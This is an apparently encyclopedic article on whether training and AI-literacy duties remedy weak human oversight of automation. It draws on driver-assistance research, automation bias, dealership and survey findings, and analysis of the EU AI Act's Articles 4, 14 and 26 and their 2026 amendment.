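# Training and AI-literacy mandates as a remedy for ineffective human oversight

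## Supervising automation and the case for training

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person watches the system at work and corrects, overrides or stops it when it goes wrong. Power stations, chemical plants and airlines have relied on it for decades, and lawmakers now rely on it for artificial intelligence. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires organisations to give the oversight of high-risk systems to competent, trained people. It also requires them to support AI literacy among their staff, which means the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks. These duties are a response to the fact that people are often poor at supervising machines. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, had documented this long before modern AI.

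Since about 2015, carmakers have sold ordinary drivers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises, and they have tried to explain those systems through manuals, dealers, on-screen tutorials and warnings. The effects of that teaching on drivers' knowledge, attention and actions are some of the best available evidence on how similar training requirements might help the people who oversee AI.

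### The driver as supervisor

SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A Level 2 driver-assistance system, also called partial automation, steers and controls speed together, but the driver must watch the road and intervene. SAE (2022) tells drivers that "you must steer, brake or accelerate as needed to maintain safety". PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) repeats SAE's reminder that people at this level are driving even with their feet off the pedals. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes the driver's job as "You drive, you monitor."

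At Level 3 the system drives and prompts the person to take over when it can no longer handle the situation. A Level 2 driver cannot count on being prompted. If the car drifts towards a barrier or fails to slow for a stopped lorry, the driver has to notice, decide that the system will not handle it, and act. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* (Biondi, Horrey and Donmez, 2023) describes the driver's role as shifting from operating the vehicle to supervising a system.

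A radiologist who checks an AI's reading of a scan and a recruiter who reviews an AI's ranking of applicants have much the same job as a Level 2 driver. Experts from computer science, psychology and law met in 2025 to work out what overseeing AI involves. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, their report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, defines it as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while the system runs, to reduce risks sufficiently. A Level 2 driver fits that definition. One of the working groups described the human problems that arise in such oversight, including attention, workload, bias and training, as "old human factors wine in a new bottle."

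The resemblance has limits. A driver has seconds to act and a strong interest in not crashing. The recruiter may have days, but gets no visible warning that the ranking is wrong, and its errors harm someone else. The recruiter's employer can also schedule, test and repeat training, whereas a carmaker has little influence over customers after the sale. The driver findings on attention and over-trust therefore probably carry over well, while those on reaction time probably apply mainly to AI that acts fast. Findings on how few drivers ever see the teaching material may be too pessimistic for a workplace.

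Aviation is the other common comparison. Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits* quotes Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who studies automation, on being "on the loop," meaning that the operator interacts with an automated system only intermittently. Air traffic controllers and most airline pilots work this way, and Tesla has likened its Autopilot to the pilots' systems. But a Level 2 driver must supervise constantly, which is harder.

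### Four terms

A *mental model* is a user's beliefs about what a system does, when it works and when it fails. Someone who turns a thermostat up to 30 degrees to warm the house faster has a wrong mental model, because most thermostats set the temperature at which the heating stops, not how fast the house warms.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or its silence, over other evidence, as when a driver follows the satnav past a sign that the road is closed. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) distinguish errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. In a 2016 experiment recounted in the Harvard law journal's JOLT Digest, every participant made an error of commission by following a guide robot in a simulated fire,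 although the robot had malfunctioned earlier. The bias can persist even when people have time to reflect. In the UK Post Office case, which Kahn and colleagues cite, 736 sub-postmasters faced wrongful prosecution because people believed a faulty accounting system over substantial evidence against it.

*Complacency* means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. For example, a writer whose spell-checker has caught every error so far stops rereading and sends out a letter containing a wrong word that is spelled correctly. Checking a good system less often is not complacent in itself. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring the tendency, says complacency occurs when a person monitors an automated system, checks it less than some norm requires, and performs worse as a result. What the norm should be is often unclear.

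A *takeover* is the moment a driver or operator resumes control from the automation, such as when lane markings disappear at roadworks and the driver starts steering.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why supervision goes wrong, and is mostly about process plants. It describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation itself makes people worse at both watching and taking over.

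Bainbridge drew on vigilance research from around 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Later experiments tied the problem to reliability and to competing tasks. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, review a study by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people who were not pilots ran a simple flight simulation. They had to keep the aircraft on track, manage fuel and watch for system faults. They caught over 70% of the faults when they watched for them without automation, but substantially fewer when automation did the watching and they had to catch what it missed while still steering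 and managing fuel. Their detection rate did not fall when supervising the automation was their only task. People seem to have moved their attention to wherever it looked more useful, which is sensible as long as the automation works.

Drivers in principle have only one task, but a phone or their own thoughts can become another. In a simulator study that Gouraud and colleagues also describe, Casner and Schooler interrupted pilots during the approach to landing to ask what they were thinking about. When pilots had more automation and nothing to do, they spent more of the freed time thinking about unrelated matters than planning the flight.

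People monitor automation somewhat more closely when it is less reliable. One experiment cited in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* found that people caught more failures when the system failed more often, but they still did worse than people doing the task by hand. The same paper notes that both experts and novices become complacent. An on-road study summarised by Biondi and colleagues compared manual with Level 2 driving in a Volvo, a Tesla, a Nissan and a Cadillac. Vigilance declined more steeply in Level 2 mode, and the size of this effect varied considerably between the cars, so design evidently matters too.

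Bainbridge observed that physical skills fade without use, so a once-experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one" when the time comes to take over. Operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge's last irony is therefore that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person. The paper supports both sides of the argument about training, because it explains why supervisors need more of it and why much of it may not work.

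### Three ways oversight fails

When an overseer fails to catch a failing system, the cause may be ignorance, inattention or incapacity. Each calls for a different remedy.

*Ignorance* means the person does not know the system's limits. A driver who believes the car brakes for every stationary object has no reason to brake first.

*Inattention* means that the person knows the system's limits but is not watching. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, was probably better placed than almost anyone to know Autopilot's limits. He tested it in a Model X in the weeks before Autopilot's first fatal US crash in 2016. In an email he wrote afterwards, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, he said he had grown so comfortable that he passed exits while busy with emails and calls, and added, "I know, I know, not a recommended use".

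*Incapacity* means that the person is watching but lacks the time, information or authority to act. The newsletter article *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that any intervention safety depends on must leave enough time for a human to perceive, decide and move. Even experts can lack information. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which someone who must take over suddenly cannot do. Bainbridge added that when a computer decides faster and on more factors than a person can follow, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules, so the monitor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Many AI overseers are in this position. A reviewer whose objections the organisation routinely ignores lacks the authority to act.

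This division fits fairly well with a more philosophical one in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) hold that an overseer is effective only with causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Their example of lost self-control is someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person cannot help losing focus. The match is not exact, because knowledge in their sense covers both how the system works in general, which a course can teach, and what it is doing right now, which an overseer can learn only from a display or a clear view.

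HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, offers a rule of thumb for which errors training can address. It separates mistakes, where people do the wrong thing believing it to be right, from slips and lapses, which happen in familiar tasks that people perform without much thought. Training is the key to avoiding mistakes. It cannot eliminate slips and lapses, although better design can make them rarer. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, guidance from the Irish regulator HSA, uses driving as its example of a task where slips occur.

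By that rule, training is best suited to ignorance. It might also reduce deliberate inattention, such as a driver picking up a phone, because that breaks a rule, and HSE lists explaining the reasons for rules among the ways to reduce violations. It can do much less about attention that drifts during a long, uneventful task. Training can help a little with incapacity, since Bainbridge thought that heavily practised responses could gain time in failures that are not too fast. But those responses require frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and training cannot give a reviewer the authority to say no.

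These causes combine in real accidents, which helps the case for training. A driver may look away because they wrongly believe the car sees everything, and correcting that belief might also improve their attention. Much of the dispute about training is about how often that happens.

### Why training is a reasonable answer

Drivers get very little instruction in using automation. Kahn and colleagues report that many acquire driver assistance because they bought a newer car, and learn what it does as they go, sometimes from written notes that come with a software update, with no exam or certificate. Drivers can begin to misunderstand and misuse the system after only a few encounters. Jake Nelson of the American Automobile Association called for more rigorous driver training in Axios' *Cars could get more dangerous before they get safer* (2022), saying, "You can't fake it 'til you make it at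 highway speeds." In Jalopnik's *Automation Transformed How Pilots Fly Planes*, NASA researcher Steve Casner said that airlines put real work into training for automation, while in cars he saw only "assumptions."

Training is also cheaper than redesigning sensors or adding driver-facing cameras, and it can reach people whose cars were built without those changes. Popular Science's *Humans don't know how to drive self-driving cars* proposed short courses, like the Saturday classes some US states require for a boating licence, on how the automation works, where it fails, and why drivers must be ready to step in. Kahn and colleagues want qualification standards for users of AI more generally.

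The strongest argument for training is almost a matter of logic, since nobody can correct a system without some idea of what correct behaviour looks like. Bainbridge saw only two ways to supply that idea, special training or special displays. The 2025 expert group counted training among the conditions necessary for oversight but insisted that it is not itself oversight. Evidence that trained people still fail does not show that untrained people would do as well.

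The argument establishes that understanding is necessary. Whether a duty to train produces enough understanding, and whether that understanding leads to safety, are empirical questions. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a 2024 paper on why control passes between drivers and cars, says that training could raise awareness of a system's limits but may be insufficient.

### From a duty to train to fewer accidents

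For a training duty to prevent an accident, six things have to happen.

1. **The material reaches the person.** When Tesla changed Autopilot's alerts and controls in a 2023 recall, owners received an optional text summary, and Kahn and colleagues note that users' videos show how easily they could ignore the instructions.
2. **The person learns it.** Bainbridge doubted that people understand much of what they hear in a classroom without practical exercises, because they have no framework to fit it into.
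3. **The person remembers it when it matters.** Recall depends on use. Bainbridge invited readers to think of a school subject they once passed an exam in and have not thought about since. A reliable system gives its supervisor few occasions to use the lesson.
4. **It changes attention.** The driver looks at the road more, or the reviewer opens the file behind the score.
5. **It changes the decision to intervene.** Looking is not enough: in Volvo's test-track experiments some drivers who knew the system's limits had their eyes on an obstacle and still hit it.
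6. **The intervention prevents harm.** It has to come in time, and it has to be the right one.

The losses compound from step to step. As an illustration, if each of the six steps succeeded for 80% of the people who got through the one before, the training would work for 0.8⁶, or about 26%, of trainees. In practice, the success rates would differ, the steps would not be independent, and some people would already know the material. A step can even have the opposite of its intended effect. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which a little familiarity with a technology made people overconfident about what it could do.

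The steps also help in reading studies of training. A higher quiz score straight after a tutorial is evidence about learning, but weak evidence of how the same driver will behave months later on a wet motorway. A study that tracks where drivers look measures attention, but not the steps that follow it. Very few studies can count accidents, which are rare and have many causes, so most claims that training makes people safer rely on an assumption about the later steps. HSE includes that assumption among the common pitfalls in managing human failure, describing it as relying on operators being well trained when it is not clear how the training relates to preventing accidents.

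## What the EU AI Act requires of AI users and overseers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on *providers*, which develop AI systems, and *deployers*, which use them. Its strictest rules on oversight concern high-risk systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists robot-assisted surgery, exam scoring, credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples.

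Private motorists are not deployers, because the term excludes personal, non-professional use. Most of the Act's high-risk rules also do not apply directly to AI built into cars, which EU vehicle-approval law covers separately. Driver-assistance systems therefore serve only as a comparison for the Act's requirements.

Article 4 of the Act sets a general training duty for almost any organisation that develops or uses AI, but it requires little. Articles 13, 14 and 26 set a stricter duty, but only for high-risk systems and not before December 2027.

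### AI literacy for everyone who works with AI

The definition of AI literacy given earlier comes from Article 3(56), which also includes awareness of AI's opportunities. The definition is mostly about what people know and does not mention staying attentive or catching an error while a system is running. Of the six steps between a training duty and a prevented accident, it covers roughly the first two, in which people receive the material and learn it.

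Article 4 made AI literacy a legal duty from 2 February 2025. The original wording, reproduced in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf, such as contractors. Organisations had to consider what all these people already knew, where they would use the system, and on whom. Recital 20, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes the aim as giving people "the necessary notions" to make informed decisions about AI.

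The definition also covers "affected persons", such as job applicants whom a system ranks, but Article 4 does not require anyone to teach them.

The Act did not define "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. The phrase "to their best extent" made the requirement a duty of effort, so a company that made a serious attempt had probably complied even if its staff learned little. Regulators could still use "a sufficient level" as a standard, though a vague one, for judging what staff knew.

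### The 2026 amendment

In late 2025 the European Commission proposed removing the AI-literacy duty from companies. Under the proposal, the Commission and the member states would foster AI literacy "instead of enforcing unspecified obligations on operators", according to the Commission's FAQ. Deployers of high-risk systems would keep their separate training duties.

In June 2026, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved a smaller change that left the duty with companies but reduced what it demands. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, requires only that companies take steps to "support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, and specifies that they do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The Commission and member states must now support companies' efforts,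 and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

Recital 8 of the amending regulation gives two reasons for the change. Stakeholders had reported that a stringent duty did not suit every type of provider and deployer, and data indicated that it added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms. The recital also states that AI literacy should be a strategic priority whatever the law requires. It offers no evidence on whether literacy measures had improved anyone's use of AI, and there had been little time to collect any.

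The practical loss may be small, since the old duty already required only effort and regulators never enforced it. The Commission had said national authorities would begin enforcing Article 4 on 2 August 2026, and the amendment removed the stricter version six days before that. But it also removed the only wording in Article 4 that referred to a result.

### What overseers of high-risk systems must have

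The stricter duties begin with the provider, which Article 13 requires to supply instructions for use. These must include the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. They must also describe the human oversight measures, including any technical aids for interpreting the output. An organisation that uses the system can turn these instructions into a course for its staff.

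Article 14 concerns the design of the system. People must be able to oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply it in such a way that overseers can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
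- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Most items on this list address ignorance, through understanding and interpretation, or incapacity, through the means to override or stop the system. Little besides the item on automation bias addresses inattention, and that item refers only to awareness of the tendency. A person can be well aware of a bad habit and still have it, as the case of Tesla's former president showed.

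Article 26(2), the Act's clearest training requirement, says deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". A reviewer who has completed a course but has no power to reject the system's output does not meet this standard. A reviewer who has to check 400 files in an afternoon arguably does not meet it either, since support presumably includes enough time.

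Under Recital 91, the competence this duty requires includes "an adequate level of AI literacy". Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but create no duties themselves. This one may matter more since the amendment, because the new statement that companies need not guarantee any level of literacy refers only to the duty in Article 4. A regulator could therefore still argue that an overseer of a high-risk system must reach an adequate level.

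Regulation 2026/1744 delayed the application of Articles 13, 14 and 26(2) without changing their wording. For the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the articles now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The Commission had proposed these as the latest possible dates, with the rules applying earlier if technical standards and other support were ready, but Parliament and Council made the dates fixed.

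The rules also won't cover many systems at first. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Later units of the same type and model share this exemption. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The amendment also narrowed the rules for products. Where a product's own safety law already gives equal or better protection, the Commission must relax duties such as those in Articles 13 and 14, but not those in Article 26. Industrial machinery now falls almost entirely under separate machinery law instead of the Act. The Commission must add the Act's design requirements to that law, including those on oversight and instructions, but Article 26 is not among the provisions it must carry over. Employers whose staff watch AI-controlled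 machines may therefore face no direct equivalent of Article 26(2), although general workplace-safety law also requires training.

### What counts as compliance

The main guidance on Article 4 is the European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from May 2025. The Commission wrote it for the original duty, but measures that satisfied it will presumably satisfy the weaker duty too.

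Under the guidance, an organisation should give its people a general understanding of AI and of the systems it uses. It should also consider whether it is a provider or a deployer, what risks its systems carry, and what its staff already know, and base its training on the answers. For example, staff who use ChatGPT to write advertisements should be told about specific risks such as hallucination, where a model produces false statements. People with a degree or experience in AI development normally need no further training, depending on the tool. Asking staff to read the instructions for use "might be ineffective and insufficient".

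The guidance requires much less proof. An organisation needs no certificate and can keep an internal record of its training or other guidance instead. It does not have to measure what employees know. The Commission also maintains a public collection of companies' literacy programmes for others to learn from, but states that inclusion does not imply endorsement or evaluation, so a company could in good faith copy a programme that no one has checked for effectiveness.

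An inspector could still object to a generic course that ignored the staff's work. But the inspector would be judging the course's content, and could find it suitable without learning whether anyone who took the course became better at catching errors.

The high-risk articles set a higher standard but share this limitation. They require documents, design features and suitably qualified people. Article 14 comes closest to requiring a result, because it says people must be able to oversee the system "effectively". Article 26 also makes deployers monitor how the system operates, but it doesn't make them check how well the overseer performs. Even Article 9(5), which lists training among a provider's risk measures, sets no test of whether trained overseers catch errors.

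### Who enforces the duties

National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check whether products comply with EU rules, enforce Article 4 against most organisations. The Act's EU-wide maximum fines do not cover breaches of Article 4, so national law determines the penalties. According to the Commission's guidance, a penalty is more likely when there is proof that a lack of training or guidance led to an incident. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Five Takeaways from the EU Commission's AI Literacy Q&As* reports that a commissioner from the Irish regulator expected a breach to count as an aggravating or mitigating factor in a wider case rather than lead to a case of its own.

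Since the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office has had exclusive authority over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It can fine the providers of those systems up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching any applicable provision, including those missing from the list. A major AI developer could apparently face an EU-level fine for neglecting its own staff's AI literacy, while a hospital that buys its product would face whatever penalty national law provides for the same neglect.

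Article 26 is on the list, so once it applies, a deployer that assigns an untrained or powerless overseer to a high-risk system risks a fine with the same ceiling. This gives deployers a much stronger incentive than Article 4 does.

### Can the law require awareness?

The requirement to keep overseers aware of automation bias has drawn particular criticism. *Automation Bias & the Proposal of the EU-Regulation on AI*, a 2022 paper on the draft Act, described this "seemingly small requirement" as difficult to comply with. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) provide the fullest legal analysis in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. To their knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias explicitly, and they found little explanation for the choice. An earlier opinion of the European Parliament had cited experiments on over-reliance and called for safety by design together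 with oversight "based on appropriate training", but the final recitals omit that passage.

Laux and Ruschemeier's main complaint is that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones. Article 14 addresses providers, who control the interface and the instructions. But automation bias also depends on workload, tiredness, training and whether people have to answer for their decisions, and deployers control most of these. They suggest reading Article 26(2) together with Article 14, so that deployers must also enable awareness wherever they control the causes of the bias. They call this reading plausible, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

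The duty would also be hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, so a court would probably look for signs that the bias had occurred. One bad decision seldom proves that, because the reviewer may have considered the wrong output carefully and agreed with it. Laux and Ruschemeier think that recreating the situation experimentally would usually cost too much, and expect courts to rely on expert witnesses who examine the records. Time stamps showing that someone approved 200 recommendations at four seconds each would be fairly good evidence of the bias.

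Providers may also treat the duty as a notice requirement and only tell overseers that automation bias exists. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading. They argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, the measures must make the bias less likely. This fits the article's purpose, but providers could reasonably reply that overseers need only be "enabled" to remain aware of the bias, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. A clear warning in a sensible interface arguably does that. Courts are unlikely to settle the question before the article applies.

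Training that constantly reminds overseers of automation bias may lead them to reject correct outputs, which also harms people. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the Act may tolerate this error more readily than automation bias because the decision stays with a human.

They propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI. The standards could include a checklist of known causes and remedies. They write that testing each oversight arrangement for bias might be the "gold standard", but they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would require such expensive testing for every high-risk system.

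There is a serious case for flexible wording, which Laux and Ruschemeier partly accept. They warn that prescribing the same awareness measures for all uses would miss important features of each context. The Commission also defends flexibility under Article 4, arguing that AI literacy is a broad topic and the technology changes fast. A translator using a chatbot and a radiologist checking scans need different training, and a syllabus written into law in 2024 would already be out of date.

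This is a good argument against a fixed syllabus but a weaker one against measuring results, because an employer that has to show its overseers catch errors can still choose how to train them. The better objections to measurement are that it costs money, which matters to small firms, and that in some jobs people disagree about what counts as an error.

### An employer that screens CVs

Suppose a retailer buys a system that ranks job applicants, and a recruiter reviews the ranking before inviting anyone to an interview.

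Article 4 already applies, so the retailer must do something to support the AI literacy of the recruiter and of anyone else who uses the system on its behalf, such as agency staff. A session on how the ranking works, where it can go wrong and how it might discriminate, along with a note of who attended, would probably be enough, and nobody has to check what the recruiter learned.

The other duties begin on 2 December 2027. Article 13 requires the vendor to tell the retailer what the system is for, how accurate it is and, where appropriate, how it performs for groups such as women or older applicants. Article 14 requires the vendor to build the system so that the recruiter can understand, question and override a ranking. The vendor must also enable the recruiter to stay aware of automation bias, perhaps by putting a reminder on the screen or hiding the score until the recruiter has read the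 CV. Article 26(2) requires the retailer to choose a recruiter with the right competence and training, and to give them the authority and support to reject the ranking. If the vendor first sold the same model in spring 2027 and never significantly changes its design, none of these high-risk duties will apply, and the retailer will have only its duty under Article 4.

Even a well-trained recruiter may find it hard to say what counts as an error. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier research, the vendor of a hiring system states that the selection rate for any group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's selection rate (30%) is 75% of the men's (40%), which is below the vendor's threshold. But with so few applicants, selecting one more woman would make the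 rates equal, so the recruiter might reasonably judge the selection fair. EU discrimination law has tended to rely on context more than on statistical thresholds, so the vendor's figure alone does not determine whether the selection is discriminatory.

Other errors are clearer, such as when the system misreads a foreign qualification and ranks a strong applicant near the bottom. The recruiter has attended the training session and can override the ranking, but after months of sensible results now reads only the top ten CVs, so the applicant hears nothing. An inspector would find adequate instructions, a warning about automation bias, an attendance record and a recruiter with formal authority, and might well find no breach. The retailer could discover the problem by planting a few wrongly ranked CVs each month and counting how many the recruiter catches, but the Act does not require this.

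What the recruiter actually does may matter more under EU data-protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case, about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the score had decisively shaped the final decision, even though a person formally made it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can still be found to be automated even if the AI Act's oversight duties were met. So if the recruiter always follows the ranking, the retailer could have a data-protection problem however good the training was.

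## Owner's manuals and dealership explanations

Car buyers have long had owner's manuals and explanations from salespeople, which are roughly equivalent to the AI Act's instructions for use.

Most of the research on manuals and dealers concerns two features. *Adaptive cruise control* holds a set speed and slows down to keep a gap behind the vehicle ahead. *Lane centring* steers continuously to keep the car near the middle of its lane. A driver who uses both at once is supervising a Level 2 system.

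### What salespeople tell buyers

In spring 2016, researchers from MIT's AgeLab posed as customers at 18 car dealerships around Boston and asked salespeople about safety features. *Case Study of Today's Automotive Dealerships* (Reimer, McAnulty and colleagues, 2017) reports that some dealerships made a real effort to educate customers, but a number of salespeople could not explain the technology adequately, and a few gave false information about safety-critical systems.

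In GBH's *Do You Know What Your Car Does* (2017), Hillary Abraham, one of the researchers, described a salesperson who said that a car with park assist would park itself while the driver kept their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals. With most such systems the driver still has to brake, so a buyer who believed the salesperson could have hit a parked car.

The researchers chose luxury, mass-market and "safety-focused" dealerships, according to Consumerist's *Car Dealers Aren't Great At Explaining New Safety Features To Buyers* (2017). Ford and Chevrolet dealers did worst. Subaru's sales staff were well trained and had printed and digital material to show customers. BMW dealers employed "geniuses" who taught customers about the technology while someone else handled the sale. The ranking covers six brands and 18 dealerships, or about three visits per brand, so it is weak evidence about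 any one brand. The BMW arrangement is still interesting, because a salesperson who dwells on what a feature can't do may lose the sale.

According to MIT News, Abraham told the Wall Street Journal that the problem was due to poor training, high staff turnover and the expectation of more work after the sale. Manufacturers also don't own the dealerships, so they have limited control over what customers hear. Robert O'Koniewski of the Massachusetts dealers' association told GBH that the training manufacturers gave dealers varied widely, and that customers should do some research too.

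Salespeople now seem to receive training. For the National Academies' *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education and Outreach* (2025), researchers phoned 26 dealerships across the United States to get interviews with ten salespeople. Nine of the ten had received training on driver assistance, mostly through the manufacturer's online modules, and most had also tried the features while driving. Salespeople typically needed up-to-date certificates to sell cars, although some dealerships let staff with lapsed certificates keep selling used ones.

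Ten people is a very small sample, and dealerships that train their staff well may have been more willing to talk. The bigger weakness is that the interview script covers what the training included, who gave it and whether it was compulsory, but has no question that tests what the salesperson knows. Like an employer's record of AI-literacy training, the interviews show that training took place but not what customers are told as a result.

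### What drivers hear and read

The best evidence on what reaches drivers comes from a survey for the AAA Foundation, a US road-safety charity. Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, questioned 3,466 American drivers who had recently driven a car with adaptive cruise control or steering assistance. Those who had bought a car with adaptive cruise control recalled the following about the seller:

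| What the seller did | New-car buyers | Used-car buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned adaptive cruise control | 66% | 52% |
| Gave a positive opinion of it | 47% | 36% |
| Explained how to turn it on and off | 34% | 23% |
| Explained its operating conditions | 15% | 9% |
| Explained when it may not work as expected | 12% | 6% |

New-car buyers were about four times as likely to recall hearing praise for the system as hearing when it might fail. For lane centring, only 10% of new-car buyers and 7% of used-car buyers recalled hearing when it might not work. Some of these conversations took place up to five years earlier, so buyers may have forgotten warnings, but any warnings they had forgotten were no longer helping them.

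Almost all new-car buyers and 89% of used-car buyers said their car came with an owner's manual, and about half of those with adaptive cruise control had read about it there. But reading about a feature may only mean looking up which button turns it on. In a 2001 study by Leonard, only 2 of 78 people had actively looked for safety information in their manual. Buyers in the AAA Foundation survey most often learned about the system by driving with it, and they said this contributed more to their understanding than anything else.

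People who drove someone else's car learned much less from either source. Among renters whose car had adaptive cruise control, 19% said someone had mentioned it and about 9% had read about it in the manual, yet 78% used it. More borrowers had been told about it (40%) or had read about it (about 16%), probably because the owner was often a friend or relative. The closest equivalent in AI oversight may be an agency worker or a colleague covering for someone on leave, who uses a system without having attended the session where the employer introduced it.

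At the end of the survey, Mason and colleagues also tested whether drivers would take a free lesson, offering about 3,600 of them a link to five minutes of reading. Only 11% opened it, and 4% looked at any of the information. One version of the invitation included people's own scores on a knowledge test, which might have been expected to show them that they needed the lesson. Only 6% of the people who received it clicked, the lowest rate for any version, compared with 14% for a plain invitation.

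Of the same people, 96% had said they wanted to learn about a vehicle's systems in at least one of the situations they were asked about, such as buying or renting a car. They may have meant it but wanted to stop after spending about 19 minutes on a paid survey. A link in a survey is also a poor substitute for a lesson in a new car. Still, the result is a reason not to treat stated interest, or the existence of good material, as evidence that people will learn.

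These figures don't apply to compulsory workplace training, but they may be roughly right for guidance that a company only posts on its intranet, especially since just 36% of respondents wanted to learn about a vehicle's systems when driving it for work.

### Feeling informed and being informed

In the AAA Foundation survey, new-car buyers were more likely than used-car buyers to give the highest rating to their own understanding of adaptive cruise control (44% against 38%) and lane centring (38% against 31%).

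Mason and colleagues also gave everyone 28 true-or-false statements about what the two features do and where they fail. One false statement was that adaptive cruise control provides full braking power when a frontal crash is imminent. New-car and used-car buyers scored nearly the same, with 64.7% and 65.1% correct on adaptive cruise control and 66.8% and 67.2% on lane centring.

People also knew less than their scores suggest, because anyone could get about half the answers right by guessing. If a person knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, their expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so a score of 65% implies that they knew only about 30% of the answers. This is a rough guide, because people with false beliefs do not guess at random.

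The survey can't establish why new-car buyers felt better informed, but what they heard from sellers may explain it. Sellers talked to them for longer, were more positive, and demonstrated the system more often (29% against 20%). Most of the additional information was about what the feature was for and how to use it, which would make drivers comfortable with the system without teaching them much about its limits. New-car buyers were also slightly more likely to have used adaptive cruise control regularly before.

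Experience on the road may not correct the impression. Only 15% of new-car buyers and 13% of used-car buyers could recall adaptive cruise control behaving unexpectedly. A driver who wrongly believes that the car will brake for any stationary vehicle could drive for months without encountering one it fails to brake for.

A Toronto survey points the same way. DeGuzman and Donmez (2021), whose results Mason and colleagues summarise, compared owners of cars with adaptive cruise control with people who had never driven with it. Owners answered 52% of the questions correctly and non-owners 47%. On the system's limitations, the two groups knew about the same. Owners had a manual, often a conversation with a dealer, and usually experience of the system, although about 12% had never used it. All this was associated with an advantage of five percentage points. (The 52% is not comparable with the 65%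 in the AAA Foundation survey, because the questions differed. The National Academies found that researchers have no validated test of drivers' mental models.)

An earlier American survey did find a gap between new-car and used-car buyers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Information on advanced features is less likely to reach used car buyers* (2022) compared 402 people who had bought their cars new with 362 who had bought them used. It found that 84% of new-car buyers knew their car had blind-spot warning, compared with 72% of used-car buyers, and that 77% of new-car buyers and 66% of used-car buyers could accurately describe what lane-departure warning does. However, Mason and colleagues point out that the gap in awareness was statistically significant for only one of the four features in the survey.

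The surveys also measured different things. IIHS tested whether people knew that a feature existed and could say what it did, while the AAA Foundation asked more detailed questions of people who had all recently driven with such features. New-car buyers could well do better on the IIHS questions without doing better on the AAA Foundation's.

Neither survey suggests that more explanation reliably produces more knowledge. In the AAA Foundation survey, new-car buyers were told more than used-car buyers but knew no more. In the IIHS survey, used-car buyers were more likely than new-car buyers to say that the salesperson had discussed the features at length and demonstrated them on a test drive, yet they knew less. IIHS suggests that some used-car sellers may be giving information that isn't very useful.

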